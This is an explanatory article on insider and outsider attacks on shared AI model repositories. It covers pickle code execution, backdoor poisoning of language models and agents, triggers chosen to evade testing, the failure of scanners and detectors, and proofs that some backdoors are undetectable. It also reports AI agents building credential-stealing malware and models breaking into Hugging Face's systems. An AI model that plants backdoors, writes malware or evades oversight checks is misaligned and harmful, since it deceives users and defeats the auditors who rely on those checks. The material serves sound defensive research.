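# Insider tampering and outside attack in shared AI model repositories

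## How a shared model reaches its users, and who can change it on the way

A pretrained model is an AI model that one organisation has already trained and that others can run as it is or adapt to their own tasks. Training from scratch takes a great deal of data, computing power and skill, so many developers download a pretrained model instead. They usually get it from a repository, or hub, which is a public service, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download models and almost anyone can upload them. Several parties handle the files before they reach the user, and people at each stage may be able to change them. Some have legitimate access to the model, for instance because they work for the company that trained it. Others have to break in, impersonate someone or exploit a flaw.

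Model sharing has grown quickly. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) identified Hugging Face as the largest repository, with 60,904 public models. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) put the number at more than 3 million, roughly fifty times as many, and reported more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the platform.

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the purchase has not closed, so Hugging Face still belongs to its existing shareholders. Fortune (2026), citing a securities filing, reported an expected closing date in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the same target on 4 December, subject to clearance by regulators. The US Justice Department is asking how the deal would affect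 competition, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal also matters for security, because a major publisher of models would employ the people who run the servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company is the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform.

### What a release contains

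The provider is the organisation or person that trains or adapts a model and publishes it. The provider uploads a release, which is a set of files that the user's software reads together.

| Part of the release | What it does | Data or code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model behaves | Data in a safetensors file; a pickle file can also run code |
| Configuration | Settings such as the number and size of the model's layers | Data, though it can direct the software to code elsewhere in the release |
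| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes | Mostly data; some releases add code |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | A small script |
| Model code | Builds the model when the user's software has no built-in version of its design | Code |

Whether the weights are safe to open depends on the file format. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and it was long the default for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and running models. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that opens the file carries them out in order. In *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face explains that some of these instructions import and call Python functions. Whoever makes the file can therefore run code on the machine of anyone who opens it, even before the model is used. Pickle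 has proved hard to retire, and in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits, a security firm, still described its use as a pervasive problem.

Hugging Face designed safetensors as the replacement. A safetensors file has a short header describing its tensors (grids of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. It contains nothing to execute, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now holds the trademark and governs the project, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work.

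GGUF is a popular format among people who run compressed models on their own computers. Debian's copy of the specification calls for a single file with all the information needed to load the model, including its settings. The file usually also contains the chat template, which NobodyWho, a project for running models locally, describes as a script in the templating language Jinja2. Good loading software only lets the script assemble text, but anyone who edits the template still controls what the model reads and can change its answers without changing the weights.

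A provider whose model has an unusual design can ship custom Python files with the weights, and the user's software runs them if the user allows it. Storing the weights as safetensors does not protect against malicious code in those files. Code can also be stored inside the model file itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the example of Keras, another toolkit, whose "Lambda layers" let a developer store a custom operation as Python code. Opening such a model could run the code, and later versions of Keras added a safe mode to prevent this.

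### One model from training to use

Suppose a small company, Calder, trains a language model named Tern, which reads motor insurance claims and recommends whether to pay them. Calder controls the training data, the training run, the tests and the documentation, so it can build in any behaviour it likes and vouch for the result. A single employee with access to the data or the finished weights can make similar changes, but has to get them past colleagues.

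Next, somebody at Calder uploads the release through the company's account. When Jiang and colleagues examined Hugging Face, a member of such an account with the "writer" role could change every repository the organisation owned. An engineer given that role to look after a minor Calder model could therefore have replaced Tern's files, as could a thief with that engineer's password.

Once Tern is on the servers, a repository employee with access to them could alter the stored files without a login from Calder. An outsider who breaks into the servers could do the same. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that two OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face's data processing systems in July 2026. Such a break-in does not by itself mean that anyone altered a hosted model.

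Tern is too big for an ordinary laptop, so a hobbyist with no connection to Calder downloads it, compresses it by storing each number less precisely (quantization), and publishes the result as a GGUF file. Such copies are common, and the GGUF loading example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* downloads one from a third party's account. The hobbyist can alter the weights, the settings and the template. A signature on Calder's release would prove cryptographically who approved the files and that they have not changed since, but it would not cover the hobbyist's new file.

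Third parties alter many models, often openly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July 2026 with tags saying that someone had removed their safeguards. A saboteur would leave off the tag. An honest hobbyist can also pass on harm unknowingly. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the side effects of compression set off the bad behaviour, so a full-size Tern from a dishonest provider might pass every test and go wrong only after somebody else compressed it.

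An insurer now downloads Tern and opens it with loading software, the libraries and tools that read a release and run the model. The maintainers of that software, and of every package it depends on, can change what happens on the insurer's machine. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test builds. Machines that installed it sent the attacker usernames, settings and private files, whether or not the models on them had been tampered with. Honest maintainers can also make mistakes that leave flaws for a malicious model file to exploit.

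The user is the last person able to change Tern. The insurer's staff can train it further on their own claims, rewrite the template or swap in a different copy. They can also pin the download, which means fixing it to one exact version and checking it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Pinning protects the insurer if someone silently replaces the file later. But if the pinned version was already corrupt, the insurer will get the same corrupt file every time.

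### Two kinds of harm

A corrupted release can harm its user in two ways. One is through malicious code that attacks the user's computer when the software opens a file or runs the release's own code. The malicious code can typically do anything the program that loaded it is allowed to do, such as copy passwords or install other programs, regardless of how good the model's answers are. Smith and Ingram note that more than 100 malicious models exploiting the weakness in pickle turned up on Hugging Face in early 2024.

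The other harm is hidden behaviour in the weights, which corrupts what the model does without affecting the computer. Tern might judge claims soundly but recommend payment whenever the repair bill comes from one particular garage. Such behaviour, which appears only under conditions the attacker chose, is called a backdoor, and the garage's name is its trigger. In a 2017 experiment, Gu and colleagues trained an image model to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a yellow square. A backdoor may still work after the user trains the model further. Jiang and colleagues point to an attack where this happened even though the attacker knew little about the user's data.

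The right defence depends on the harm a user faces. If Calder moves Tern's weights from pickle to safetensors, the weights file can no longer run code, but the garage backdoor remains because it consists of ordinary numbers, which safetensors stores unchanged. An antivirus scanner can't detect it either. *Model Manipulation*, from the American research organisation RAND, warns for this reason of "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect". By contrast, testing Tern's recommendations for a month would not reveal a program that copied the insurer's passwords on the first day.

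Some attacks that alter a model's weights are still attacks by malicious code. Jiang and colleagues describe a demonstration called EvilModel, in which researchers hid pieces of malware among a model's weights. The weights only store the payload, the harmful program, which does nothing until separate starting code unpacks and runs it.

Agents, which are models that can run commands or use other tools, are harder to classify. Smith and Ingram warn that an agent with access to a terminal can execute code. A backdoor could therefore lead such an agent to damage the computer by deleting files, even though the release contained no malicious code. A file scanner would miss the backdoor, but limiting which commands the agent may run could prevent the damage.

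### Insiders and outside attackers

Security engineers start from a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they want and when they act. For shared models, the main division is by access. An insider has legitimate access to the model before or at release. An outside attacker has no such access to the provider's model and must break in, impersonate someone or exploit a flaw. The hobbyist who compresses Tern has only the public files, so he or she is an outside attacker if the compressed copy is malicious. There are eight combinations of attacker and timing.

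People use "insider" for at least three different positions, and what protects the insurer depends on which one is meant. If Calder as a whole is dishonest, its internal reviews, test results and signature protect nobody, because the attacker produces all of them. If one Calder engineer is dishonest, those controls may well catch the change, provided the engineer does not also run them. A dishonest employee of the repository had no part in the training and can act after Calder has finished its checks. In that case Calder's signature helps if the insurer verifies it, because the repository's staff do not hold the signing key.

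Published work differs on who counts as an insider. RAND lists insiders with access to development or deployment environments alongside stolen credentials, compromised suppliers and tampered packaging, and rates manipulation of a model as moderately difficult and high in consequence. Jiang and colleagues define the insider at an open repository as a rogue employee of the repository or someone else with access to its servers, and count the maintainers of individual models as outsiders. But they also write that misbehaviour by a maintainer can become an insider attack. Defining the insider by access to the model removes this ambiguity. Under that definition, the Calder engineer is an insider wherever Tern is published, and repository staff are a separate group.

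### What the 2022 Purdue study found

Jiang, then at Purdue University, and colleagues made an early attempt to examine these risks across several repositories. They found eight through a web search and sorted them by who may contribute. Only Hugging Face was open, accepting uploads from anyone without review. At gated repositories, including TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub, staff checked each submission. The two commercial repositories, from Nvidia and the makers of MATLAB, published only their own staff's models. Restricting contributions reduced the choice of models, and TensorFlow Hub, the next largest repository after Hugging Face, had 1,273.

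The threats listed in the paper still account for most of those in the field. They include poisoned training data, backdoors in weights, malware inside models, rogue repository staff, stolen accounts and uploads under names that resemble a trusted one. The safeguards were weak. According to the paper, many open repositories did not properly verify that the file a user downloads is the file the provider uploaded, so a dishonest employee could swap it. Hugging Face was the only open repository in the sample, so "many" rests on one case. Signing was optional, as was the badge confirming that an account belongs to the organisation it names, and many organisations had not applied for the badge. The antivirus scanner was designed for traditional software and could not detect attacks specific to models.

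One study used the history of changes on Hugging Face to work out how many repositories each account could alter. A small number of accounts could alter a disproportionate share, and an attacker who took over one of them could influence hundreds of models. The study also tried to reproduce the accuracy that providers had documented. Of 239 models, 148 had a documented accuracy that could be checked, and some missed it by more than 5%, including models from large technology companies. These gaps are not evidence of tampering. Honest models show them too, so a user who finds Tern less accurate than its documentation promises cannot take the gap as a sign of attack.

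Hugging Face has since extended its checks. It now scans every file for malware each time a provider commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and its documentation also covers scanners from two outside firms, Protect AI and JFrog. A separate scan lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones, but Hugging Face warns that this is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user. It also warns that signed uploads establish where a file came from but do not guarantee that it is safe.

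## A classification of attackers by access and timing

The eight combinations of attacker and timing come from research on malware hidden among the weights of openly shared language models. To find out who could realistically carry out such an attack, the researchers listed every combination of three choices and ruled out the ones they thought impractical. They concluded that the provider is the most dangerous attacker. They compared insiders and outsiders directly, but some of their assumptions no longer hold.

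### The eight cases

This classification separates attackers by what they know, when they hide the payload among the weights, and when they add the starting code that runs it. The provider has internal knowledge, with full access to the weights and the files that store them, and everyone else has external knowledge. Attackers can hide the payload during training or during sharing, the stage between the end of training and the user's download. They can add the starting code either during sharing, inside the model's own files, or during deployment, through the software the user installs to load the model. These three distinctions, with two options each, give eight cases.

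| Case | Attacker | Payload hidden during | Starting code added during | The researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Insider | Training | Sharing | Possible but costly |
| T2 | Insider | Sharing | Sharing | The gravest threat |
| T3 | Insider | Training | Deployment | Dismissed |
| T4 | Insider | Sharing | Deployment | Dismissed |
| T5 | Outsider | Training | Sharing | Dismissed |
| T6 | Outsider | Training | Deployment | Dismissed |
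| T7 | Outsider | Sharing | Sharing | Possible, but needs a flaw in the repository |
| T8 | Outsider | Sharing | Deployment | Possible, but needs a flaw in the loading software |

In T1, Calder works malware into Tern's weights during training, then adds the starting code to the files it uploads. In T2, Calder trains Tern honestly, then changes the finished weights and adds the starting code before the upload. T3 begins like T1 and T4 like T2, but in both, Calder leaves the starting code out of the release and gets it to the insurer through the loading software.

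In the other four cases, the attacker is outside Calder. In T5, the outsider gets malware into Tern's weights while Calder is still training and later adds starting code to the published files. T6 is the same except that the starting code comes through the insurer's loading software. In T7, the outsider alters only the published release, changing both the weights and the starting code. In T8, the outsider hides malware in the published weights and relies on the loading software to start it.

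### From eight cases to one

The researchers dismiss T5 and T6 because an outsider has no access to the training run. They dismiss T3 and T4 because a provider who already controls the release gains nothing by also tampering with somebody else's software. The second argument depends on how much extra effort the tampering takes, which varies between providers. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, one of the main libraries for loading models, and Nvidia, a major publisher of models, will own Hugging Face if it completes its purchase. An organisation that both publishes models and maintains the loading software would find T3 and T4 much easier than Calder would, although it would have to make the change in code that anyone can read.

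Four cases remain. Hiding a payload during training (T1) would interfere with learning, and the provider would pay for the extra computing. An outsider has to find a flaw in the repository (T7) or in the loading software (T8), which the researchers expect to take a lot of computing power, and a quick patch could force the attacker to start again. A provider who tampers at the sharing stage (T2) faces none of these problems, since it already holds the finished weights and the right to publish them. The researchers therefore rank T2 as the most severe threat. They treat T7 as an indirect version of T2 and leave it to later work.

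To show that T2 is practical, they altered four open language models with 4 to 13 billion parameters and submitted the files to four scanners, including VirusTotal and the pickle scanner used on Hugging Face. No scanner flagged any of the files. The scanners also missed five older methods of hiding malware, so their weakness is not limited to one technique.

The experiment gives less support to the ranking. The researchers had access to the model files from the start, as any attacker would after getting in. The same scanners would also miss the altered file if an intruder put it on the repository's servers. The result therefore shows that an insider could succeed, but it cannot establish that insiders are more dangerous than outsiders.

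### Where the ranking runs into trouble

"Internal" access is easy to get, because anyone with an account can publish a model and have complete control over its files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an example from research by the security firm JFrog. On 24 November 2026, a newly created account published what looked like a tuned version of the Llama language model. Its files contained a program that an AI agent had built to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The eight-case scheme counts this uploader as an insider, on a par with Calder, even though Calder has an audience that trusts its name and nobody had any reason to trust the new account.

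Outsiders often don't need to find a technical flaw, although the scheme also assumes they do. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) classifies attackers by route instead. One kind copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and uploads the result as an improved version. Another hijacks a trusted maintainer's account and replaces the real files. A third intercepts the download, for instance through a compromised mirror (a server that keeps copies of files for others to download). The first two can succeed without any flaw in the repository's software. The scheme doesn't cover someone who steals a Calder engineer's password and so has an outsider's knowledge of Tern but an insider's power to replace it.

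A provider can tamper with a model in a short final round of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small, specialised set of examples. This avoids disturbing the main training run, which the objection to tampering during training assumes an attacker must do. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that worked 97% of the time by adding only 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones. The altered part can also be small, such as an adapter, a compact file of adjustments that users merge into a base model. Many developers publish adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in an adapter, and put the number of adapters on public repositories in the hundreds of thousands.

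Those experiments involve hidden behaviour, so they don't refute the researchers' claims about hidden malware. They do blur the line between T1 and T2, which matters when Calder chooses its checks. If an employee alters Tern after Calder has approved the weights, Calder can catch the change by comparing the hashes of the approved and uploaded files. If the employee instead slips bad examples into the last round of fine-tuning, the approved file is already corrupt, so the hashes match.

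The most dated part of the argument is its account of how much effort it takes to find flaws. AI agents now do much of this work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the evidence up to November 2026 and found that agents can discover flaws in real software and prove they are genuine without human help, with about the precision of an expert. That includes agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one test on a production codebase, 94.5% of the flaws such a system reported were real. The public catalogue of software flaws gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. People with no previous credit for finding a flaw earned 70% of the credits, so the work no longer requires much of a track record.

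Both model repositories and the software that loads models have had security flaws. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exploited two weaknesses in its data processing, although the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. That same month, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a widely used library that allowed a malicious repository to run code on any machine that loaded it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) describes a less serious flaw in Transformers, which saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission but did not run it unless the user agreed.

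Patching doesn't make attacks harder as reliably as the researchers assumed. In a sample of disclosures that Lbath and colleagues examined, flaws typically took 96 to 119 days to fix after being reported, in every year from 2016 to 2026. Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that finders reported to them in bulk. Most software for loading models is open source, and Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expects this problem to be worst in open-source projects, where AI can multiply the reports without adding people to review them.

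Easier discovery has not yet led to faster attacks, however. Among flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, the typical delay between the catalogue entry and official confirmation of an attack has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues also suspect that code owners have gained the most so far, because the number of flaws that vendors and projects disclosed in their own software rose 2.8-fold, against 1.6-fold for those disclosed by third parties. These figures cover software in general, and model loaders may differ. They undermine the claim that outsiders lack the resources to look for flaws, but they don't prove that outsiders now have the easier task.

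Even if T2 were the easiest attack, it would not necessarily do the most harm. Expected harm depends on how often people attempt an attack, how often it works, how many users load the result and how much each of them loses. A respected provider has many users but may never attempt an attack because it has a reputation to protect. A stranger can upload a malicious model every day and still reach hardly any users.

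### Hidden behaviour needs a different scheme

The eight cases describe malware that an attacker hides in the weights and starts with separate code. A backdoor needs no such code because its trigger alone activates it, so the third choice no longer applies and the eight cases reduce to four. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safe file formats and model scanners deal only with code that runs when a file opens, so they do not stop backdoors.

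Openly malicious code doesn't fit the scheme either, since it doesn't have to be hidden in the weights. The account behind the fake Llama model returned five hours later under a new name with a model that had no weights. According to ThreatRoundup, Hugging Face showed no warning on it.

In their study of backdoors in agents, Boisvert and colleagues classify attackers by what they control, regardless of who they are. The attackers they consider know what the agent can see and which actions it can take, but cannot see the developer's training run.

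| Attacker's position | What the attacker must control | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | A small share of the training examples | Fine-tunes a model on data that includes the bad examples |
| Backdoored base model | A published model with the backdoor already inside | Downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data |
| Poisoned environment | A web page or tool that another agent meets while collecting examples | Fine-tunes a model on what that agent recorded |

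Suppose Calder wants a version of Tern that can look up repair prices online. Calder might buy recorded examples of such searches from a supplier, who could add a few malicious ones. It might start from somebody else's published base model, which contains a backdoor. Or it might have a stronger AI model browse garages' websites, then train Tern on a record of what that model did. The owner of one website could plant instructions that mislead the stronger model, and Tern would learn to repeat its mistakes. The website's owner would not need access to Calder's data or training run.

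The eight-case scheme rules out attacks by outsiders during training (T5 and T6), which include poisoned data and poisoned environments. This is reasonable for hidden malware, because an outsider who can't reach Tern's weights can't write a chosen piece of malware into them. But the outsider can still affect what Tern learns by influencing its training examples, so the scheme is wrong to rule out T5 and T6 for hidden behaviour.

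The division by Boisvert and colleagues also has gaps. It leaves out stolen accounts, break-ins at the repository and flaws in the loading software, because their subject is how backdoors get into training. It puts everyone who publishes a backdoored base model in the same category, whether a large company or a person with a day-old account. Both schemes cover a provider who knowingly publishes a corrupt model, but neither covers an attacker who takes over a real provider's account.

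### Seven attackers

To be useful for defence, a list of attackers has to separate those whom different checks would stop. Seven types cover most attacks on a shared model. The first six can do harm through either malicious code or hidden behaviour, while the seventh relies on code. The right-hand column gives the closest of the eight cases for each type.

| Attacker | What the attacker starts with | How a corrupted Tern reaches the insurer | Nearest case |
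|---|---|---|---|
| Whole provider | The data, the training run, the tests, the signing key and the provider's good name | Calder publishes it knowingly | T1 or T2 |
| Lone employee | Part of that access, and colleagues who may notice | Calder publishes it without knowing | T1 or T2 |
| Thief of a publisher's account | A stolen password or access token | The thief uploads it from Calder's real account | None |
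| Intruder in the repository | A way into the repository's own systems | The intruder changes the files after Calder has uploaded them | T7 |
| Impersonator | An account or model name that resembles a trusted one | The insurer mistakes it for Calder's model | None |
| Unknown uploader | An ordinary account | The insurer knowingly chooses a stranger's version | T2, but without a trusted name |
| Exploiter of loading software | A flaw in the software that opens models | The insurer's software opens a file built to exploit the flaw | T8 |

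The whole provider and the lone employee need separate rows because Calder's internal controls can stop an employee but not Calder itself. The impersonator and the unknown uploader may both publish from new accounts, but only the impersonator deceives the insurer about who they are. An identity check would expose someone who opened an account in Calder's name, but it would find nothing wrong with someone who offered a compressed Tern under their own name.

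One person can fill two of these roles. An attacker who exploits loading software usually also has to publish a file, and may do so as an unknown uploader or from a stolen account. The insurer then has two chances to stop the attack, by refusing the file or by updating the software.

Some attackers resemble one of the seven without matching it exactly. A dishonest member of the repository's staff and someone who intercepts the download both belong with the intruder, since checking Calder's signature would expose any of the three. Someone who plants malicious code in a package that the loading software depends on belongs with the exploiter, since the harm occurs on the insurer's machine however carefully Calder has protected Tern. An outsider who poisons training data acts earlier than all seven. Calder would publish the resulting model in good faith, so the best chance of catching the attack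 is through the checks on data and behaviour that Calder also needs against a dishonest employee.

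## How a provider or its staff can alter a model before release

Anyone at Calder who works on Tern before its release has a chance to corrupt it. An employee who prepares the training data can add mislabeled claims. One who runs the final round of fine-tuning can slip in examples at the last moment or change the training code. Anyone with write access to the finished weights can edit the numbers directly or replace the whole file, and anyone with the upload credentials can publish a different version from the one Calder's testers approved. Calder's good reputation can help a backdoor spread, because it attracts customers and makes them less inclined to check what they download.

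A dishonest provider has all of this and also runs every internal check. Calder could choose tests that avoid the bad examples and publish accurate but incomplete results.

A lone employee usually has only part of this access and has to guess which tests honest colleagues will run. How much protection those colleagues give depends on how Calder divides the work, which internal approval rules are meant to govern. At a company with three engineers, the person who fine-tunes the model may also test and upload it, which leaves that person about as free to tamper with it as the company itself.

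### How a backdoor becomes part of the weights

During training, the software shows the model an example, compares the model's answer with the label (the answer the trainers marked as correct) and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. It does this whether or not the label is actually correct. Suppose an employee adds 100 inflated claims that all name one garage, each with the label "pay". The model can fit all its examples by judging ordinary claims on their merits and treating the garage's name as a reason to pay. This second rule is spread across the same weights that let Tern read claims, so a reviewer can't find it by reading them, the way they might find a suspicious line in a program.

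Ordinary tests miss the rule because they rarely include the trigger. If the garage appears in one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 test claims has about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999^1000). If it does appear, the testers see one more wrong recommendation on top of the 50 or so that an untampered model with 95% accuracy would make. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that no genuine claim contains, and then random sampling will never find it.

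A trigger can be a natural-looking phrase. In one web-browsing test by Boisvert and colleagues, such a phrase worked 98.2% of the time when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, while a random string of similar length worked 8.4% of the time. A reviewer who searches Calder's training data only for gibberish would therefore miss the more effective kind of trigger.

### An experiment with a malicious provider

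In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acted as a provider poisoning its own model. TypeSafe's model Jev answers questions by choosing from a fixed list of options, so that other software can act on the answers. The researchers could not retrain Jev, so they used NanoJev, a small open model of the same kind. They trained it on 1,000 made-up customer messages covering three tasks, including sending each support request to the right team. They intended the backdoor to send any request containing its trigger to the billing team.

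The experiments used two triggers, a rare two-letter word and the name "James Bond", and two training methods. One method used labelled examples, and the other used feedback on the model's own answers. The attacker corrupted this feedback by marking the wrong answer as correct.

| Training method | Poisoned records | Success with rare word | Success with name | Accuracy on clean messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
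| None (original model) | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 84.0% |
| Labelled examples | 5% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 92.3% and 92.6% |
| Labelled examples | 10% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 90.4% and 90.5% |
| Feedback | 5% | 82.8% | 98.2% | 92.5% and 94.0% |
| Feedback | 10% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% and 93.2% |

In the last column, the first figure is for the model triggered by the rare word, and the second is for the model triggered by the name.

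All the corrupted models were more accurate on clean messages than the original, because the training that corrupted them also taught them the three tasks. A customer who compared the models on accuracy alone would have chosen a corrupted one. The results don't include a model given the same training without poisoned records, so they can't show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy. Raising the share of poisoned records from 5% to 10% lowered accuracy by about one or two percentage points, a difference that is hard to measure reliably with 200 test messages.

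The experiment was small. NanoJev descends from a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, and another AI model wrote the messages. But people download models of this size from providers they know little about. The public model NanoJev is based on had more than 900 downloads from Hugging Face in a month.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

An insurer might hope to remove a backdoor from Tern by fine-tuning the model on its own clean claims. Boisvert and colleagues tested this approach on agents that had learned to leak a user's details when they met a trigger. They first corrupted the agents by poisoning half of the training examples for those that handle customer requests and a quarter for those that browse websites, then fine-tuned both on clean data. For the browsing agents, they used the original training set with every poisoned example removed, which is a more thorough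 clean-up than most customers could manage.

Even after the agents were trained on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service agents and every time in the browsing agents. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to behave differently when it appears. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a customer watching only performance would have thought the training was going well.

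Another of their tests suggests that a backdoor can survive clean training even when far less than half or a quarter of the data is poisoned. Starting from a model trained with 5% poisoned examples, they rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. Its success at those tasks rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. Larger models were no safer. With 5% poisoning, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

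The defences they tried did poorly. One of them, Watch the Weights, finds the main changes fine-tuning made to a model and flags inputs that activate those changes unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless browsing tasks. The researchers attribute the customer-service result to the examples of normal inputs they used to set up the method, which were mostly of a different kind from the airline tasks in the test. An insurer with years of its own claims to use as examples might be able to set it up better.

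Four AI models that screen text for harmful content also failed to find the poisoned training examples. None caught more than 8% of those that the researchers had added directly. One of the four flagged more than half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in such work. These results matter to Calder because screening the training data is one of the few checks that could catch a dishonest employee's attack before the model learns it.

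In 2024 Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that a provider could alter a pretrained model so that fine-tuning stored some of the customer's own examples in the weights. An attacker who later obtained the fine-tuned model could recover those examples, which for the insurer would be real claims with names and addresses.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical tool, existing or future, can always detect a backdoor in some models. The proof depends on certain widely used cryptographic assumptions.

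A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "pay" and "refuse". A dishonest trainer can produce a corrupted classifier along with a secret key, which lets its holder change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. Calder could sell this as a service, telling a claimant which pence to alter on a repair bill so that Tern approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the corrupted classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

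An auditor's chance of finding tampering depends heavily on their access to the model. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A white-box auditor has the complete model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that such an auditor can run every black-box test and also inspect the weights and training data. Anyone who downloads Tern has its weights, so white-box results matter most for shared models.

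The black-box result covers every method of training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Without the key, an auditor would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input. Having the weights doesn't make forgery easier, though someone who inspects them carefully might notice the signature checker, since the construction doesn't hide it. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

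The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. The main example is a method called random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

The method draws g and b at random before training, which sets only the weights w. A dishonest trainer uses the correct data and otherwise follows the method, but draws the g values from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to x shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term, and therefore of the sum, which flips the answer.

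Telling the rigged values from honest ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The researchers also built a backdoor of this kind for another common type of network with a single hidden layer, using a different assumption.

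Even if Calder could prove to an auditor that it had run the right training program on the right data, a backdoor might have come in through the random numbers used in training. Calder would also have to show that it drew those numbers fairly, or let the customer supply them.

Both kinds of backdoor have weaknesses. With random Fourier features, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the planted ones, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power.

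Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that the standard training method leaves every weight unchanged, whatever data the customer uses. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original and is only slightly deeper. Fine-tuning could not remove a backdoor from it, but the customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

### Whether the proof applies to language models

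The white-box proof does not cover a model like Tern. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), showing that corrupted weights look the same as honest ones requires knowing how the honest weights are distributed. This is possible when a method draws weights from a known formula, but a pretrained model's weights come from long training, and nobody has a formula for them. The paper looks for a way to extend the idea to pretrained image classifiers with many layers.

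Bogdanov and colleagues extended this work to deep networks that meet certain conditions. The first layer must compress the input with a random matrix that training never changes. The later layers must not enlarge or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. In one demonstration, the network produced nearly identical outputs for two clearly different images of an ankle boot.

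Within those conditions, this backdoor is harder to detect than the 2022 ones. Honest and corrupted training produce any given set of weights with almost equal probability, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart. But most language models don't meet the conditions, because their first layer is trained along with the rest.

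Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to language models in 2024. Their method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its inner workings. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as "far from practical". The 2024 proof also compares the corrupted model with an untampered one that already contains scrambled programs. Ordinary language models contain no such programs, so an auditor who found one in Tern would have good reason to be suspicious.

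*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a result that is closer to practice. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. An auditor who can see those weights may have no efficient way to work out what triggers the backdoor. This is a weaker property than undetectability, because the auditor might still be able to tell that a backdoor exists.

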